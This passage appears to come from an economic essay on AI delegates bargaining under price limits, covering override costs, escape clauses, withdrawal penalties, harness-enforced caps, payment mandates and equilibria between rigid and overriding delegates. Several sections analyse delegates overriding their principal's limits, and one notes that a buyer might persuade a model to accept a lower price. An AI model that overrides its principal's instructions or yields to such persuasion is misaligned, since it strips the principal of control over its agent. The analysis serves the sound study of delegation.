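The seller could write the exception into the instruction, setting a limit of $180 that drops to $150 if a published price index for such items falls by a quarter. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a fall, and that it would reduce every buyer's valuation from $200 to $150. A limit that stays at $180 has an expected value of 0.95 × $80 = $76. With the exception, this rises to $78.50. With a general permission to override, she would earn only $20 whether or not the index fell.

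The buyer can read the index himself and cannot change it by arguing with the delegate, so the trigger doesn't weaken her leverage. But the trigger covers only events she has thought of. Sandholm and Lesser add that sometimes only one party can observe an event and may lie about it. The buyer might not be able to check whether the dealer has really closed, or whether the seller has found another one.

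Broader wording would cover more surprises, but "unless the market changes dramatically" would give the buyer something to argue about in almost every sale.

### Making an override expensive

The seller could instead set a financial penalty for breaking the limit. Suppose she binds herself to give an amount *c* to charity if the item sells for less than $180. The delegate still requires a sale to leave her at least $20 better off after the donation, so its floor rises to $120 + *c*.

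| Cost of an override (*c*) | Price | Seller's gain after the donation | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120 | $20 | $80 |
| $30 | $150 | $20 | $50 |
| $50 | $170 | $20 | $30 |
| $60 | $180 | $80 | $20 |

A small cost raises the price the buyer pays without helping the seller, who gives the whole increase away. The buyer has to meet the limit only when *c* reaches $60, and the seller then donates nothing. In the earlier example, by contrast, the seller kept whatever the delegate's reluctance to disobey added to the price.

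As with any such penalty, the buyer must be unable to get it waived.

Costs of backing down help a bargainer more when both sides name their prices at once. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, finds that a bargainer's share rises with the bargainer's own cost of each further concession. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, reaches a similar result in a model where each side either accepts the other's price or sticks to its own. If every dollar of concession costs the seller an extra $4 and the buyer almost nothing, the price in the running example is at least $180. If it costs each of them an extra $4, the price is between about $144 and $156. The prices they name are compatible, so neither side pays the cost of conceding.

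If the buyer sees the seller's limit and then makes a final offer, a charge of $4 per dollar conceded protects her less than a fixed charge of $60. Conceding the first few dollars costs her little, so the buyer can offer $168. She accepts, pays a $48 charge and is left with a gain of $20.

### An escape clause for emergencies

Central banking has a version of the costly override meant for emergencies. Rogoff's strict central banker keeps inflation low but responds too little to large shocks. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, describe Lohmann's 1992 remedy, in which the government appoints a strict banker but keeps the power to override her at a cost. In normal times the cost outweighs the benefit, so the government leaves her alone. In a severe shock the government would override her, and that threat makes her respond. New Zealand's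 government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances".

A $60 cost would work in much the same way for the seller. While the dealer is in business, the delegate never accepts less than $180. If the dealer closes, the delegate can accept $150, which leaves the seller $90 better off after the cost. But unlike the shocks that wage-setters face, the buyer's offer is chosen strategically. If he knows the dealer has closed, he can offer $80, so the clause still saves the sale but leaves her only $20 after the cost and gives him most of the benefit.

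Mihov and Sibert object that Lohmann's scheme requires the government to precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override. The table above shows how much precision can matter: the seller gains $80 if an override costs $60 but only $20 if it costs $50. People must also believe that the government will step in during a crisis and stay out otherwise. Nobody can define a crisis exactly, so an opportunistic government may claim one.

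Their alternative is a two-member committee with overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to surprise the public with inflation, but early in their terms they vote against it to appear strict, unless a shock is too large to ignore. The committee can therefore respond flexibly to shocks without a trigger or government intervention. This relies on members caring about their reputations, so it would not help someone selling a single item in private.

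### Paying to withdraw from a deal

Sandholm and Lesser's levelled commitment contracts allow flexibility after the agreement instead of before it. Either side can withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance, and a larger penalty makes the contract more binding.

Suppose the buyer will learn next week whether the item is worth $200 or $90 to him, and considers both equally likely. On average it is worth $145 to him, so he would refuse a binding contract at $180. The most the seller could get from a binding contract is $145, a gain of $45. If she instead offers the item at $180 and lets him withdraw next week for $15, he gains $20 half the time and loses $15 the other half, an average gain of $2.50. She either gains $80 or keeps the item and collects $15, an average gain of $47.50. Both do better than under a binding contract at $145, and her delegate never goes below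 its limit.

Nobody has to verify what the buyer learned, because he decides for himself whether withdrawing is worth the $15 penalty. If the item turns out to be worth $200, his threat to withdraw is not credible, since he would lose the $20 gain and pay the penalty. The arrangement protects the price only if the delegate refuses to offer a discount when the buyer threatens to withdraw.

When both sides can withdraw by paying a penalty, each may wait for the other to withdraw first and pay, so the contract can survive even when ending it would be better. Sandholm and Lesser show that such contracts can still raise both sides' expected gains, and can make deals possible that neither would sign if they were fully binding. But these contracts address only changes that come after the sale, so they don't help a seller whose limit was already too high to attract a buyer.

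### Asking a principal who is slow to answer

A delegate that thinks the limit is wrong can ask the seller instead of deciding for itself. The buyer then has to consider whether she will answer before he gives up or somebody else buys the item. If she would approve $120 whenever she heard about it in time, he tests the limit only if he thinks the chance of a timely answer is above 25 per cent, the same threshold that applies to an override. That chance was well below 25 per cent for Schelling's board of directors, which could not meet for months, but it could be higher for a seller who carries a phone.

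The seller can keep more of her leverage by restricting what the delegate may tell her when it asks for a new limit. It could report that the dealer has closed, but not that the buyer has offered $120. She would then set a limit without knowing of any offer, as she did at the start, and might choose $150. The delegate would have to ask at fixed times, since otherwise she could guess from a request that an offer was waiting. A buyer could still plant false news, but the seller may be better placed than her delegate to call the dealer and check.

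Delay also makes this method weak in an emergency. If the item has to be sold tonight and the seller answers tomorrow, the delegate is no better off than one with a rigid limit.

### A delegate that may only ask for more

The seller could let the delegate raise her limit when it learns something useful, but never lower it. Raising the limit is not an override as defined here, since "accept nothing under $180" does not oblige the delegate to accept $180. This discretion does not reduce the commitment value of delegation, because the buyer cannot get a lower price by persuading the delegate to use it.

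Suppose the delegate comes to believe the buyer values the item at $200 and raises the limit to $195. If it is right, the seller gains $95 instead of $80. If the buyer will not pay that much, the seller gains nothing. The change is worthwhile only when the delegate is at least 84 per cent sure the buyer will pay. An overconfident delegate would lose sales it would have made at the original limit, and two delegates with this power could drive each other into a stalemate. Buyers would also learn to say less about how much they wanted the item. And since the limit can only rise, the delegate cannot correct it if the seller set it too high.

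### What the law does with an unauthorised sale

The limits considered so far depend on what the delegate or the seller decides, and the law will not always enforce them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the summary of American law discussed earlier, an agent who exceeds his instructions can still bind the principal if he has apparent authority, meaning that the other party reasonably believes the agent has permission because of something the principal said or did. A buyer who has never seen the $180 limit, and who deals with someone the seller has presented as her salesman, may be able to hold her to a sale at $150.

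A buyer who has read the limit has no such belief to rely on, so showing it to him also stops him from enforcing a sale that breaks it, like the one at $150.

But the seller can still ratify the sale, which has the same effect as authorising it from the beginning. If the delegate brings her an unauthorised sale at $120, she approves it because she could get only $100 from the dealer. If the buyer expects this, he offers $120 even though he knows the delegate has no power to accept. He takes little risk, because he can generally withdraw until she ratifies. She also cannot ratify the sale but change the price, because ratification covers the whole transaction or none of it.

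So if the seller would ratify the deal, agency law alone does not preserve her commitment. She would also have to give up the power to ratify or attach a penalty to using it. An official negotiating under a statute is in a stronger position, because a superior who could not have authorised the deal cannot ratify it either.

These rules are harder to apply to AI delegates because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. A court would have to decide whether a program's acceptance counted as the seller's own even though she had forbidden it and the buyer knew she had.

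### Caps that software enforces

A technical cap can prevent the sale. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model and surrounding software. Part of that software, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can require approval for some of them. The seller's harness could block any acceptance below $180. A buyer might convince the model that the seller would love to sell at $120, but the harness would stop the acceptance from reaching him.

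But he cannot see inside her software, so he may not believe the block exists. Reid and colleagues observe that when agents from different organisations interact, the available controls depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. Payment systems could provide some of that infrastructure. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to let AI agents buy things with a user's permission. The user can sign a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a price limit. Others can use the signature to check that the user gave those instructions and that nobody has altered them.

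A buyer who values the item at $200 could use such a mandate as a strategic limit by signing one for $120 and having his delegate show it to the seller. But a signature proves only what he has authorised so far. If he can sign a new mandate for $180 in a few seconds, the seller has no reason to treat $120 as final. The mandate would become a commitment only if the issuer refused him another one for the same item until a stated time and the seller could check this.

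The price limit also serves two conflicting purposes. As a safeguard against a faulty agent, it should be the most the buyer is willing to pay. But a seller who can read that limit learns the buyer's true reservation price, and Liu's experiment shows that this can turn out badly for the buyer. As a bargaining position, the limit should be lower, but it will then block some purchases the buyer would have wanted. A payment system could reduce this conflict by keeping the safeguard private and letting users publish a separate commitment.

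A spending cap also does little for the seller, who needs a minimum on what she receives. She could sign and lock that minimum, and a marketplace could enforce it by refusing to complete a sale below it. The marketplace would also have to stop the two sides from finishing the deal elsewhere or hiding a discount in a refund.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers how advanced AI systems might verify each other's commitments. One suggestion is a trusted arbitrator that checks commitments but does not punish violations. It would have to cost less to run than the value of the agreements it made possible. Inspecting an agent directly may miss changes the agent made to its surroundings beforehand. The seller, for instance, might show the buyer a delegate locked at $180 after leaving a second one with permission to accept $120. Leskelä also warns that better commitments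 would strengthen threats as well as agreements. A locked marketplace would help the seller hold out for $180, but if the buyer had a locked mandate for $120, they would be back in a stalemate.

### If every delegate could override

That stalemate would not occur if every delegate were willing to override its instructions. Suppose each principal can choose a rigid delegate or one that overrides. A seller's rigid delegate holds out for $180, and a buyer's rigid delegate holds out for $120. Two overriding delegates agree on $150.

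| | Buyer's delegate is rigid | Buyer's delegate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's delegate is rigid** | No sale | $180: seller gains $80, buyer $20 |
| **Seller's delegate overrides** | $120: seller gains $20, buyer $80 | $150: each gains $50 |

If all delegates override, every sale goes through and each side gains $50. But either principal alone could then gain another $30 by switching to a rigid delegate. If principals choose without knowing the other side's choice, they are in equilibrium when 60 per cent of delegates are rigid. Thirty-six per cent of meetings then end in stalemate, and each side gains $32 on average, $18 less than if all delegates overrode.

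The first developer to allow overrides would put its users at a disadvantage. Counterparties who recognised the model would send rigid delegates against it and take $80 of every $100. Its users would still get $20 instead of nothing where talks would otherwise have ended in stalemate. But they would get $60 less wherever a rigid delegate would have won, and their counterparties would have less reason to allow overrides in return, so each developer would prefer the others to go first. Even if all developers agreed to allow overrides, the agreement would not cover organisations that can bind themselves by other means. A chain of shops with fixed prices, for example, would keep its leverage over customers whose delegates always gave in.

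Making overrides common but not universal might not reduce stalemates. In Crawford's model, both sides are tempted to gamble when the chance of being stuck is small. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, similarly find that when a group must agree unanimously, equilibria without waste exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Frequent overrides may still make the terms fairer. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study bargainers who commit to incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses. In their model, the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become.

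A milder arrangement would let every delegate change its limit, but only between rounds of talks. Miettinen and Perea describe such a case, in which delegates return to their principals for new limits after each failed round. In their model the two sides agree at once, but the side that has to make the first offer does worse. It gains nothing by committing, because it can offer whatever the other side has committed to, as long as this beats waiting for the next round. The other side knows this and commits to as much as it can. Patient bargainers with many rounds ahead still split the gains almost equally, but if there is just one round and failure leaves both with nothing, the side making the offer gets almost nothing.
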